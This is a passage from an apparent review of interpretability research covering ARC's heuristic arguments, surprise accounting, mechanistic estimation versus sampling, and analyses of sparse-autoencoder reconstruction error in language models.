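Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, describe the rule behind such guesses. If an analyst has estimates for two quantities $X$ and $Y$ but knows nothing about how they are related, the default estimate for the average of their product is the product of their averages:

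$$\mathbb{E}[XY]\approx\mathbb{E}[X]\,\mathbb{E}[Y]$$

For two events, this means multiplying their probabilities.

The main example is twin primes, which are primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. A random whole number up to $N$ is prime with probability about $1/\ln N$. If $x$ being prime makes $x+2$ no more or less likely to be prime, both are prime with probability about $1/(\ln N)^2$, so there should be about $N/(\ln N)^2$ pairs up to $N$. The same reasoning predicts about one pair between 10,000 and 10,100. It also predicts infinitely many twin primes, because the estimated total grows without limit as $N$ increases.

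The actual number of pairs in a short range may differ from the prediction by chance, just as 100 coin tosses rarely give exactly 50 heads. A more serious risk is that the presumption is wrong. One of any two neighbouring numbers is even, so 2 and 3 are the only neighbouring primes. Yet the same argument applied to $x$ and $x+1$ predicts infinitely many such pairs, with probability 1. The probabilities in a heuristic argument account only for chance, not for the possibility that someone will point out a connection that overturns the argument. Christiano and colleagues call this possibility *defeasibility*.

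New information often changes an estimate only moderately. For example, if $x$ is an odd prime, $x+2$ is also odd, which doubles its chance of being prime. Accounting for other possible divisors lowers the estimate. Together, the known corrections raise the predicted number of twin primes by about 30 per cent.

Proven bounds are a poor substitute for this kind of guess. Suppose $A$ and $B$ are each either 0 or 1, but their definitions are too complicated for anyone to prove more about them. The presumption of independence gives an estimate of 1/4 for $AB$. Guessing the midpoint of the proven range gives 1/2 for $AB$, and also for $A(1-B)$, $(1-A)B$ and $(1-A)(1-B)$. These four guesses add up to 2, but the products themselves must add up to 1, because exactly one of them equals 1 and the rest equal 0.

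Christiano and colleagues wanted a general program, a *heuristic estimator*, that would turn any set of arguments into a best guess. They list six properties it should have, including that its estimates add up correctly and that irrelevant arguments don't change them. In 2022 they knew of no estimator with all six. They also accept that a valid argument can make an estimate worse. If two unnoticed effects of +30 and −30 cancel, an analyst who learns about only one moves from a correct answer to a wrong one.

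### Estimating errors instead of bounding them

Gabriel Wu, then a visitor at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), wrote a heuristic estimator for the largest-number model studied in the formal proofs. The estimator roughly follows the reasoning of the cubic proof but approximates the error terms that the proof bounds. ARC reports that the estimator's results are much closer to the model's true accuracy than the proven minimums are.

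A sum of 32 errors, each of size 0.1, shows why presuming randomness helps. A proof that ignores the errors' signs has to allow for a total as large as 3.2. If the signs are unrelated, the positive and negative errors mostly cancel, and the total is typically about $0.1\times\sqrt{32}$, or 0.57. But if all the signs agree, this estimate is too small by a factor of more than five, and the calculation does not reveal this. Wu's result supports the presumption for one small model whose accuracy researchers could check directly.

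### Surprise accounting

Analysts can judge a proof by its length and by how tight its bound is. Heuristic arguments need a different measure, because an analyst who may assume anything can make any result look expected. ARC's measure is *surprise accounting*. It counts surprise in bits, where an event with probability $p$ has a surprise of $\log_2(1/p)$. Correctly calling one toss of a fair coin is worth one bit. The total has two parts:

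$$\text{total surprise}=\text{surprise of the explanation}+\text{surprise given the explanation}$$

The first part counts the coincidences and free choices in the explanation. The second measures how unlikely the behaviour still is, given the explanation.

ARC's worked example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight true-or-false inputs. Each half of the circuit is a tree of seven AND and OR gates that takes all eight inputs, and a final OR gate combines the two results. The gates look random, yet the circuit seems to output TRUE for every combination of inputs.

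| Explanation | Bits in the explanation | Bits that remain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| …and the NOT gates follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| …and the AND and OR gates follow a pattern | 23 | 0 | 23 |

Without an explanation, each of the $2^8=256$ possible inputs could equally well give TRUE or FALSE, so 256 TRUEs amount to 256 bits of surprise.

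An OR gate with random inputs outputs TRUE three-quarters of the time. Recording that the last gate is an OR rather than an AND takes one bit. Each TRUE then carries $\log_2(1/0.75)$, about 0.415 bits, which comes to 106.25 bits for all 256 inputs.

The NOT gates also follow a pattern. At the first layer, whenever an input to one half passes through a NOT gate, the matching input to the other half does not. At every later layer, the two halves have NOT gates in the same places. Checking this for 15 pairs takes 15 bits. Because of this pattern, the halves start out exactly opposed, with a correlation of −1. The opposition survives if two matching gates are of different types and disappears on average if they are of the same type. The analyst has not yet noticed any pattern in the gate types and treats them as random, so the correlation halves at each layer and reaches −0.125 at the final gate.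 This raises the probability of TRUE to 0.78125. The resulting saving is barely enough to offset the extra 15 bits.

The last step is to notice that every AND gate in one half matches an OR gate in the other. This takes seven more bits, one for each pair. By De Morgan's laws, "not (A and B)" equals "(not A) or (not B)", so one half always computes the opposite of the other. One of them must therefore be TRUE, which leaves no remaining surprise.

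The final explanation is a proof, but for a different circuit it might not have been. If the circuit had computed a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles its input to look random, ARC would expect no better explanation than treating the output as random. Similarly, a lookup table is a good enough explanation of a network that has memorised facts if no other explanation has a lower total.

This gives ARC a rule for when to stop explaining. Training selects weights that perform well, and the strength of this selection can also be expressed in bits. ARC considers a network fully understood once the total surprise is no greater than the strength of the selection. Whatever is still undescribed then needs no explanation. The rule is clear for a circuit whose designer can say how it was made, but for a trained network the analyst has to estimate how much selection took place.

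### Can logic and statistics share one framework?

A mathematician who spent about three months at ARC left thinking that the programme conflated two kinds of argument. Logical arguments prove statements, while statistical arguments treat unknown quantities as independent and calculate what is typical. Simple independence assumptions often work well in both number theory and statistical models, but that does not mean a single theory covers both. The critic observed that DNA interests both chemists and information theorists, yet nobody concludes that it is the basis of a theory combining the two fields. The critic also argued that independence between two parts of a circuit is a mathematical claim, which someone would have to prove for each case.

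The critic later withdrew the broad form of this objection, after a conversation with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson about what ARC calls the *no-coincidence principle*. According to this principle, if a circuit has a property that random functions almost never have, something about the circuit's construction explains it. For example, a circuit might never output 100 zeros in a row for the logical reason that its last gate always outputs 1. The reason might also be statistical. If one block scrambles its input like a random hash with 100 output bits, each input has only a $2^{-100}$ chance of producing all zeros. A full account of a real circuit may need both kinds of reason. The explanation of the Boolean circuit above combines De Morgan's laws, which are logical, with the OR gate's three-quarters probability, which is statistical. Surprise accounting measures both in bits.

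Part of the criticism remains. Some true statements have no proof, so no method can find the reason behind every surprising property. Cryptography raises a more practical problem, because a designer can hide the reason for a circuit's behaviour from anyone without a secret key. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, from June 2026, concedes that ordinary analysis of the weights would be hopeless against such obfuscation. ARC plans instead to watch the network during training and record each piece of structure as it forms. The critic, though now more favourable, thought the programme still lacked results strong enough to show that heuristic arguments are a productive field, and wanted more work on particular systems.

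### A mechanistic estimate, step by step

Consider a layer with two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, which are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The layer's two neurons first compute

$$z_1=x_1,\qquad z_2=0.6\,x_1+0.8\,x_2$$

and then apply a ReLU. The aim is to find the average output of a later neuron without running any inputs through the network.

The weights require no approximation. If the inputs have mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$, multiplying by a weight matrix $W$ gives mean $W\mu$ and covariance $W\Sigma W^T$. Here both means stay at 0 and both variances are 1. The covariance between $z_1$ and $z_2$ is 0.6, because both contain $x_1$.

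The ReLU turns the negative half of each distribution into zeros. A standard normal input then has an average output of $1/\sqrt{2\pi}$, or about 0.40, and a variance of about 0.34. For the covariance between two outputs, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, use a series:

$$\mathrm{Cov}[\phi(z_i),\phi(z_j)]=\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\frac{1}{k!}\,c_{k,i}\,c_{k,j}\,\mathrm{Cov}[z_i,z_j]^k$$

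Here $\phi$ is the ReLU, and the coefficients $c_{k,i}$ depend on its shape and on the mean and variance of neuron $i$. In the example, the first four terms are 0.150, 0.029, 0 and 0.001, which add up to 0.180. Cutting the series off after two terms loses little.

Suppose the next layer subtracts the second output from the first and applies another ReLU. The difference has mean 0 and variance $0.34+0.34-2\times0.18=0.32$. If the analyst treats the difference as normally distributed, the estimated average output is $0.40\times\sqrt{0.32}$, or about 0.23. The true average is 0.18. Presuming the two neurons independent would have given 0.33. Including the covariance therefore removes about two-thirds of the error.

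The remaining error arises because the difference is not normally distributed. Both neurons are off about 35 per cent of the time, which makes the difference exactly zero. The analyst dropped this information by keeping only means and covariances.

*Cumulants* are a series of statistics that can restore it. The first-order cumulants are the means, and the second-order ones are the variances and covariances. Those of third and higher order measure departures from a normal distribution. *Cumulant propagation* computes them through the network layer by layer, up to a chosen order, and drops the rest. Keeping more orders gives a better estimate but requires more computation.

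The approximation improves with width, because each neuron in a wide random network adds up many small and weakly related contributions, and such sums are nearly normal. Wu and colleagues note that the covariance between two different neurons in a network of width $n$ is typically around $1/\sqrt n$, which is 1/16 at width 256, so its higher powers soon become negligible. A neuron's covariance with itself stays large, so they separately treat cumulants that involve the same neuron more than once. When they removed this adjustment and a related one, the error stopped falling as the networks got wider.

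### The matching sampling principle

The usual way to estimate a network's average output is to run it on random inputs and average the results. The expected squared error is the variance of the output divided by the number of runs, so ten times the accuracy takes 100 times as many runs. Since 2025, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) has used this method as the standard for judging mechanistic estimates. ARC's *Competing with sampling* conjectures that some mechanistic estimate always does at least as well as sampling for the same amount of computation. ARC calls this conjecture the *matching sampling principle*.

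Suppose the budget is equivalent to $1/\varepsilon^2$ runs of the network $M$ with weights $\theta$. The principle requires an estimator $G$ that stays within this budget, up to a constant factor, and satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_c\Big[\big(G(\theta,\pi,c,\varepsilon)-\mathbb{E}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\big)^2\Big]\le\varepsilon^2\,\mathbb{E}_c\big[\mathrm{Var}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\big]$$

The right-hand side is the error of random sampling. Each input consists of $x$, over which the estimator averages, and a context $c$, which changes the question. The explanation $\pi$ describes the network's structure, and its length can be at most proportional to the length of the list of weights. If the context did not change, $\pi$ could state the answer.

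The estimator must also be mechanistic, meaning that it may not assume that unchecked inputs resemble checked ones. Suppose a network has $2^n$ possible inputs, a rough argument puts its average output at 0, and it outputs 1 on all 100 inputs checked. Sampling would estimate the average at 1. A mechanistic estimator with no further explanation must give $100/2^n$, because it counts the 100 known outputs and keeps the estimate of 0 for the rest. It can give 1 only if $\pi$ provides a structural reason. ARC has no precise definition of "mechanistic", so the principle is not yet a fully formal conjecture.

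The case for the principle is that any discrepancy too large to be chance must have a cause, which $\pi$ can describe. Suppose a circuit reads 100 bits and outputs 1 on 49 per cent of inputs, where a simple argument predicts 50. About 10,000 samples would reveal the difference. Perhaps only the first ten bits matter, and 49 per cent of their 1,024 combinations happen to give 1. Then $\pi$ identifies those ten bits, and the estimator uses its allotted computation to check the combinations, which calculates the random remainder without explaining it.

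ARC does not expect people to be able to read these explanations. They could be as large as the network and just as hard to understand, as long as an algorithm can use them. ARC also wants a procedure that finds them during training, using about as much computation as the training itself.

### Results on random networks and random problems

The clearest success so far is with untrained networks. Wu and colleagues studied MLPs with random weights and normally distributed inputs. They proved that, for a fixed number of layers and sufficiently small target errors, cumulant propagation can match the error of sampling while reducing the computation by a factor equal to the network's width. The theorem covers polynomial activation functions, and the experiments used ReLUs.

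To measure the errors, they first ran each network on about 17 billion random inputs. At width 256, their best methods outperformed sampling by a factor of around 1,000 with two hidden layers and of 10 to 100 with four. With eight hidden layers, the versions that tracked fourth-order cumulants began to do worse than sampling. These comparisons count arithmetic operations, and in running time the unoptimised code was often slower than sampling.

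The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products*, also from May 2026, covers a second group of problems. These include finding the fraction of true-or-false assignments that satisfy a random logical formula, and the fraction of directions that lie on the chosen side of each of many random planes. In both, each condition contributes a factor of 0 or 1, and the answer is the average of the product. ARC's algorithm multiplies in one factor at a time and simplifies the result after each step, keeping the information most likely to affect the final average. It matched or beat sampling, apart from logarithmic factors, on every problem except estimating the permanent of a random matrix of zeros and ones. The permanent is similar to the determinant but without the minus signs.

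The methods are still weak on deep networks. The Alignment Research Center's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* (June 2026) invited outsiders to improve the methods for random networks and also allowed them to use sampling. The first scored phase used networks 256 neurons wide and 32 layers deep. One contestant, jamesrahenry, reported in *predicting a network without running* that carefully designed sampling beat purely analytic formulas in that phase. One team replaced every approximation in the standard formula method with its true value, and even that version would have finished only about fifth.

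The result depends on the network's shape. In jamesrahenry's tests, the depth at which sampling overtakes the formulas rose from about 24 layers at width 64 to more than 48 at width 1,024. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* specified networks 1,024 wide and 16 deep for the second phase, which closed on 17 October. That shape should suit analytic methods much better.

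ARC had also hoped for a stronger principle, that some mechanistic estimate always beats sampling by at least a logarithmic factor. *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues, 2026) reported on 4 December that this is false in general. Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues had found estimators that achieve the speedup for several problems, including random logical formulas, but an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample and the proof that it works. The original principle, which only requires matching sampling, has not been refuted.

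### Do the results carry over to trained networks?

The presumption of independence suits random networks unusually well because their weights are independent. But training adjusts the weights together to reduce the loss, so it can create the dependencies that an estimate based on this presumption ignores.

Suppose three neurons each output +1 or −1 equally often, any two of them are independent, and the product of all three is always +1. Their means and covariances match those of three unrelated neurons. If a later part of the network computes the product, an estimate based on means and covariances gives 0, while the true value is 1. In a wide random network, three-way dependencies are weak and point in random directions, so they mostly cancel. Training can make a particular one strong because it is useful. A layer of 256 neurons has about 2.8 million groups of three and 175 million groups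 of four, and tracking all of them through every layer soon takes too much computation.

The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* acknowledges this problem and compares the task to a proof by induction, with random networks as the base case. The inductive step would be a method that updates the estimator's advice after each step of training, specifying which higher-order connections to track. ARC expects the inductive step to be much harder than the base case.

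Wu and colleagues ran into the difficulty when they used their estimates to train a network of width 8 to imitate a random network of width 16. They followed the gradient of the estimated loss instead of a sampled loss. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training. They suspect this is because their estimates have good guarantees only for random networks, and the network being trained stops being random as it learns.

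The best evidence on trained networks comes from *AlgZoo*, a collection of very small models that ARC released in January 2026. They range from 8 to 1,408 parameters. The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* describes three that read a list of numbers one at a time and output the position of the second largest:

| Parameters | Length of list | Accuracy | State of understanding in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
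| 10 | 2 | Wrong about once in 13,000 | Full |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | More or less full |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | Partial, with no competitive estimate |

In the 10-parameter model, the difference between the two output scores is linear within each of six regions of the input space. ARC derived the regions from the weights and checked each one. In four of them the model always answers correctly. In the other two it errs only when the two numbers are almost equal, because two coefficients that should be identical differ by about one part in 2,048. The resulting error rate, about 1 in 13,000, is very close to the measured one. Sampling would have needed tens of thousands of runs to do as well. The total surprise was about 40 bits: 14 for the signs and sizes of the weights, 4 for comparing coefficients in the four regions, and 22 for the two near-equalities. ARC thinks this plausibly matches the amount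 of selection during training.

The number of regions grows exponentially with the length of the list, so checking each one soon becomes impossible. For the 32-parameter model, ARC used approximate symmetries to reduce the work, and its estimates roughly matched those from sampling.

In the 432-parameter model, the researchers identified the roles of five of the 16 hidden neurons. One stores the largest number seen up to the step before last, and another stores how much the latest number exceeded that maximum. Others store the maximum with one position left out. This was enough for ARC to design a larger network by hand that uses the same idea and reaches 99 per cent accuracy. But most of the other 11 neurons in the trained model have many connections and no known role. The descriptions of the five are also approximate, and the errors matter more for the more complex neurons. The researchers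 therefore have a convincing account of part of the model, but the leftover still prevents them from deriving its accuracy.

ARC challenged others to estimate this model's accuracy as efficiently as sampling does. Readers soon made some progress. One found that a set of hidden activations depends almost linearly on the largest and second-largest numbers so far, with coefficients that change with how long ago the largest appeared. This formula accounted for 99.2 per cent of the variance. But the reader had not examined ten of the neurons and could only partly explain how the weights produce the pattern. An estimate that meets ARC's standard would have to derive such relationships from the weights, without relying on observed activations. In June 2026, ARC still described good estimates for trained networks as challenging "even for tiny models".

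Wu and colleagues suggest dividing a trained network's weights into a structured part, which training selected, and a part that can be treated as random. Researchers model singular values in the same additive way, and the risk is the same. An analyst who presumed that the random-looking directions in Staats and colleagues' image classifiers were noise could have missed that those networks had memorised wrong labels.

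Methods from the Alignment Research Center (ARC) show that presuming randomness gives accurate estimates when the weights are random and the network is wide for its depth. They do not yet show how to recognise the parts of a trained network to which the presumption applies. ARC says it does not fully understand any non-trivial problem in which structure must be identified and given to an estimator. It is looking for good examples in simple models of computation, and says that continued failure to find them would be "a huge red flag".

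## The view that the leftover is structure not yet found

Some researchers expect that much of what looks like noise in a network is features that current tools miss or describe badly. They usually make the case with sparse autoencoders (SAEs), whose errors can be measured exactly. These errors are large, and parts of them are surprisingly regular. It is harder to tell how much of this regularity consists of features the network uses.

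### Features too rare to find

In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah compared undiscovered features to dark matter. Anthropic had trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on its Claude model and found 13 million features, including some for neighbourhoods of San Francisco. But Claude could also answer questions about small coffee shops there and which streets intersect. Olah guessed that each neighbourhood has at least a hundred such places, which suggests at least a hundred times as many features, or more than a billion. He likened SAEs to a telescope that shows only the brightest stars. Better SAEs would find more features, but the rarest might stay out of reach.

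O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) recount a similar case in *Resurrecting the Salmon*. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but an SAE with 34 million latents had features for only about 60 per cent of them. Both examples rest on the assumption that each place has its own feature. If the model represents a coffee shop by combining features for coffee, a street and a name, far fewer features are missing.

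Very rare features also add little to the average error. A million missing features that each appear in one token per billion would affect only about one token in a thousand. Olah's dark matter is therefore different from the SAE error that Engels and colleagues also call dark matter. An SAE could have a small error and still miss a huge number of features, and rare features alone cannot explain a large error.

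If SAEs miss features because they have too few latents, an SAE of the same size should do better when trained on a narrower range of text. O'Neill and colleagues trained SAEs only on about 195,000 medical questions and answers, and compared them with SAEs of the same size from Gemma Scope, an open collection trained on general text for Google's Gemma 2 models. The medical SAEs explained up to 20 per cent more of the variance and had latents for specific concepts such as infectious mononucleosis. This is good evidence that general-purpose SAEs leave out structure that an SAE can describe. But narrower text may also be easier to approximate, so the improvement doesn't show that every new latent matches something the model uses.

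Shi and colleagues review two experiments that support different conclusions about what a larger SAE adds. Leask and colleagues took the latents in a larger SAE that had no close counterpart in a smaller one and added them to the smaller one. This reduced the squared error by about 10 per cent, so the smaller SAE had been missing information. Makelov and colleagues used artificial data designed to have only two features. On the usual training objective, a dictionary of 1,000 randomly constructed latents scored better than the best dictionary of two. A larger SAE can therefore reduce its error by splitting features already found, without finding new ones.

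### Errors compared with random noise

In 2024, Wes Gurnee tested whether SAE errors affect a model in the same way as random noise. Lee and Heimersheim (2024) repeated his experiment in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*. They measured how much the model's next-token probabilities changed when they replaced an activation with its SAE reconstruction, and when they moved the activation the same distance in a random direction. Like Gurnee, they found that the reconstruction changed the predictions much more than the random move did.

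A random direction is a weak comparison, though, because real activations vary a great deal along some directions and hardly at all along others, while a random step doesn't favor the directions that matter. Lee and Heimersheim therefore also moved the activation along the difference between two other real activations, and along the difference between two artificial activations drawn at random with the same averages and covariances as real ones. Both comparisons closed most of the gap, although the results varied considerably between layers. In layer 6, the SAE errors had nearly the same effect as the artificial differences.

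If activations are sums of features, the difference between two activations is also a combination of features. An error made of missing features should therefore affect the model much as such a difference does, and SAE errors do. But the artificial activations, which reproduced only the averages and covariances of real ones, gave about the same result. The experiments show that SAE errors tend to lie along directions in which activations usually vary, which would also be true of noise with the same covariance.

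### A limit on what larger SAEs can explain

If missing features were the only problem, larger SAEs should keep reducing the error towards zero. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, found that a constant term made their formulas for the error fit substantially better. *The Geometric Wall* (2026) gives the law in this form:

$$L(n,k)=A(k)\,n^{-\alpha(k)}+B(k)$$

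Here $n$ is the number of latents and $k$ is the number active at once. The first term shrinks as the SAE grows, and faster when more latents can be active. The second term, $B(k)$, is a floor that remains however large $n$ gets.

Gao and colleagues were not sure there should be a floor. They suggested that activations may contain other kinds of structure, or in the extreme case unstructured noise. Noise is very hard for an SAE to describe because it has no preferred directions. In a space of 768 dimensions, the width of GPT-2 small, the best match among 16,384 random directions captures about 2 per cent of a random vector's squared length. Doubling the number of directions adds less than 0.2 of a percentage point.

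Shi and colleagues report that Gao's team trained SAEs on pure Gaussian noise as a control. The exponent $\alpha$ was about 0.04, compared with 0.26 for real GPT-2 activations. At these values, doubling the latents reduces the shrinking part of the error by less than 3 per cent for noise and about 16 per cent for GPT-2 activations. A noisy component would therefore look almost constant over the SAE sizes researchers can test. Noise could produce the apparent floor, but so could other components that shrink slowly.

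Curved features are one such possibility. Suppose a network represents the days of the week as points around a circle. An SAE with eight evenly spaced latents, only one of which can be active at a time, leaves about 5 per cent of the squared length unexplained on average around the circle. Sixteen latents leave about 1.3 per cent. The error keeps falling as latents are added, so, as Shi and colleagues note, curvature alone does not imply a floor on the error. If two latents can be active together, four are enough to reproduce the circle exactly, one for each direction along two perpendicular axes.

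Curved surfaces of higher dimension, called *manifolds*, take many more latents to cover. Halving the spacing between latents takes twice as many on a curve, four times as many on a surface and 256 times as many in eight dimensions. The error could then fall so slowly as latents are added that it looks constant. Latents that cover a common manifold also can't be used for rarer features. *The Geometric Wall* proposes that manifold structure predicts how the scaling law differs between layers. Gao's team had established the version of the law that includes an error floor, but only for a single layer of a GPT-4-series model.

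In *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, the interpretability company Goodfire trained an SAE on artificial data containing spheres, doughnuts and other shapes. An SAE can give every point on a shape its own latent, use a few latents as coordinates for the whole shape, or do something in between, with each latent covering a region that overlaps with others. Goodfire observed the intermediate pattern in real networks. On a manifold for temperature, for example, one latent responds to cold weather and another to extreme heat. Each description is accurate locally, but neither shows that the latents belong to the same continuous scale. Goodfire recovers such scales by grouping latents whose activity is statistically related.

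Researchers still disagree about what some of these shapes are. Shi and colleagues describe a rival account in which a similar circle appears when a network compresses twelve correlated one-dimensional features. An analyst who finds a clean curve may also discard too much. In the same Anthropic update, Olah warned that if the first few directions of a manifold show a simple shape, the remaining directions can look like noise even though the network uses them to keep neighbouring points apart.

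### Predicting the error from the activation

Engels and colleagues examined the contents of the error more directly. They ran text through Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B and collected about 247,000 activations. They left out the first 200 tokens of each passage, which SAEs reconstruct more easily. They then fitted two regressions to 150,000 activations and tested them on the rest:

$$\|x-\hat x\|^2\approx a\cdot x+c,\qquad x-\hat x\approx Bx+b$$

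The one on the left predicts the squared length of the error from a weighted sum of the activation's coordinates, while the one on the right predicts the whole error vector using a matrix $B$.

A simple case shows why features an SAE misses would make the length of its error predictable. Suppose the SAE misses two features with perpendicular directions, whose strengths are 3 and 2 when present and 0 when absent. The squared length of the error is 9, 4 or 13, depending on whether the activation contains the first feature, the second or both. Three times the first strength plus twice the second gives exactly these numbers. If the strengths vary or the directions overlap, the prediction becomes approximate.

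In the experiments, the regressions predicted between 70 and 95 per cent of the variance in the squared length and between 15 and 72 per cent of the variance in the error vector, averaged over its coordinates. Engels and colleagues summarise these results as more than 90 per cent of the length and about half of the vector. The figure for the vector can mislead because, as Shi and colleagues point out, an average over coordinates is not a share of the total error. For example, if a regression predicts 90 per cent of a coordinate with variance 9 and 10 per cent of a coordinate with variance 1, the average is 50 per cent, but the regression has predicted 82 per cent of the total variance.

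The errors were also consistent between SAEs. Multiplying a small SAE's squared error on each token by a single constant predicted a larger SAE's error well, so larger SAEs mostly have large errors on the same passages as smaller ones. Simple properties of the text do not explain this, since the token's identity predicted the length of the error much worse than the full activation did, except in the first few layers.

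### Absent features, linear error and nonlinear error

The vector regression divides the SAE error into a *linear* part, which the matrix predicts, and a *nonlinear* part, which it does not. Engels and colleagues followed both parts as the SAEs grew, holding the number of active latents at about 60. For layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, Shi and colleagues give the fitted formula for the fraction of variance unexplained:

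$$0.186+2.708\,n^{-0.317}$$

This comes to about 31 per cent for 16,384 latents and 22 per cent for a million. As $n$ grows further, it approaches 18.6 per cent, though this floor is an extrapolation beyond the SAEs anyone had trained.

In the middle layers, the nonlinear part stayed nearly constant as the SAE grew, so all of the improvement came from the linear part. Engels and colleagues attribute the portion that disappears with size to *absent features*, which a larger SAE would learn. The fitted floor lies above the nonlinear part, and they call the difference *linear error*. This error can be predicted from the activation, but a larger SAE would apparently not remove it. In some other layers the nonlinear part also shrank a little, so the three-way division is clearest in the middle of the network.

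They tested whether the linear and nonlinear parts differ by training a new SAE on each. The two parts came from an SAE with about 16,000 latents and were roughly equal in size. The new SAE left 54 per cent of the variance unexplained for the linear part and 59 per cent for the nonlinear part. Latents from the linear part also scored about five percentage points higher on an automated test, in which a language model describes a latent and then uses the description to predict when it is active. These differences are modest, and the nonlinear part may still contain features, since an SAE could explain 41 per cent of its variance.

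Both parts affect the model's predictions. When Engels and colleagues added either part back to the SAE reconstruction, the model recovered about as much of its lost performance as they would expect from that part's size, with perhaps slightly more from the linear part.

They also tried to reduce the nonlinear part in two ways. One was to keep the SAE's learned directions and the number of active latents the same, but use a better search, called gradient pursuit, to choose which latents to use and how strongly. This reduced total error by 3 to 5 per cent and left the nonlinear part almost unchanged. Errors in how the encoder selects and weights latents therefore explain little of the nonlinear part, although the learned directions or the limit on active latents could still be responsible.

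The other approach used SAE reconstructions from the preceding attention layer, MLP layer and residual stream. These predicted 4 to 14 per cent of the nonlinear error and 6 to 10 per cent of the total error, leaving most of both unexplained. The SAE's own reconstruction predicted half of the nonlinear error, but this is partly circular, since that error is what remains after subtracting the reconstruction.

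### Why predictable error need not be missing features

The regressions predict an SAE's error from the same activation the SAE reconstructs. If the SAE leaves out random noise in the activation, a linear map may be able to recover that noise directly. In the earlier example, the SAE captured the first two coordinates of the activation $(4,\ 3,\ 0.5)$ and missed the third. A map that copies the third coordinate predicts the missing 0.5 perfectly, whether that 0.5 is a feature or noise.

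Engels and colleagues accept this. In their model, the error has three sources:

$$x-\hat x=\text{missing features}+\text{dense part}+\text{error introduced by the SAE}$$

The dense part of the activations could be Gaussian noise or structure that does not fit into a few directions. Researchers built artificial activations from an SAE's own latents, so that they knew every feature. They then hid some of the latents and added different amounts of noise to see where each ended up in the SAE's error. Their estimate of the dense part, which they obtained from the linear error, had a correlation of 0.98 with the added noise, so pure noise can appear as linear error.

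When Engels and colleagues instead added noise to the SAE's output, it appeared mainly as nonlinear error, with a correlation of 0.90. They conclude that the nonlinear part of real SAE error probably consists mostly of mistakes that the SAE introduces, which would mean that much of this part is not a leftover of the network.

Another of their tests shows that missing features can also appear as nonlinear error. They created activations from 100,000 random directions in 4,000 dimensions, with about 100 active at once, and hid some of those directions from a simulated SAE. Although they added no noise, a linear map could not recover everything that was missing, and it did worst when they hid an intermediate number of features. With so many overlapping directions, a map that extracts the missing features also picks up interference from the others. Engels and colleagues consider random directions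 a poor model of real activations, but the result means that neither the linear nor the nonlinear part of the error can be attributed to a single cause.

SAEs trained on medical text give some independent support to the idea that missing features cause part of the error. O'Neill and colleagues ran the same regressions and found less linear error in the medical SAEs than in the general-purpose ones. Training on narrower text thus removed some of the error that Engels and colleagues attribute largely to missing features, and the error that remained was smaller and more purely nonlinear.

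### When the percentage explained is misleading

These percentages depend on what counts as variance. In many language models, a few coordinates take enormous values on certain tokens. Delisle and Tan (2026) found in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* that these *massive activations* can put up to 99.9 per cent of the variance along a single direction. An SAE that reproduces this direction gets a nearly perfect score even if it reconstructs everything else badly.

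Their SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96 per cent of the total variance. Outside the dominant direction, however, they left 33 per cent of the variance unexplained. Delisle and Tan call the variance outside that direction *content variance*. When an SAE reconstructs the dominant direction almost exactly, the two scores have a simple relationship:

$$\frac{\text{unexplained share of content variance}}{\text{unexplained share of total variance}}\approx\frac{1}{1-w_1}$$

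Here $w_1$ is the share of total variance along the dominant direction. The ratio is about 890 for Qwen. It is only 3.3 in the middle layer of Gemma 2 9B, where $w_1$ is 0.70, but an SAE with a reported 5 per cent of variance unexplained would still miss nearly 17 per cent of the content there.

The choice of tokens can also change the score. Excluding the first token of each passage reduces $w_1$ from 97 to 3 per cent in Llama-3.1-8B, because that model's massive activations occur mostly on that token. In Qwen, the same exclusion leaves $w_1$ at 99.7 per cent. A comparison of SAE errors across models can therefore reflect how the researchers handled a few unusual tokens.

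The dominant direction also distorts which latents look important. An SAE can reproduce the vector $(2,\ 0)$ with one latent along the first axis, or with two latents, $(1,\ 1)$ and $(1,\ -1)$, whose parts along the second axis cancel. If an analyst deletes one of the two, the parts no longer cancel and the model's predictions get worse, so the deleted latent looks important. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the 50 most important latents had no match in another SAE trained from a different random start, compared with about 27 of 50 latents chosen at random.

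Delisle and Tan correct for this by removing the dominant direction before training and adding it back to the reconstruction. The most important latents then recur much more reliably. In Qwen, the correction reduced the error on content by 33.9 per cent but left about 22 per cent of the content variance unexplained. In the other models they tested, it reduced the error by 0.8 to 4.9 per cent. Most of the error in these SAEs was real, and the original scores did not show it.

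High variance is not a reliable sign of importance to the network. Shi and colleagues describe a direction in one model that had the highest variance at its location but almost no effect on the output after the first token. An ordinary SAE assigned 593 latents to this direction, while an SAE that Braun and colleagues trained to preserve the model's output assigned two.

Researchers also use "dark matter" for quantities that are not measured in variance. Shi and colleagues compare several published figures:

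| What the figure measures | Model | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Variance in activations | Claude 3 Sonnet | SAEs explain at least 65 per cent |
| Variance in activations | Gemma 2 9B, layer 20 | Fitted error approaches 18.6 per cent |
| Influence along paths from input to output | An 18-layer model | 39 per cent passes through unexplained parts |
| Prompts with a satisfying explanation | Claude 3.5 Haiku | About a quarter of those tried |

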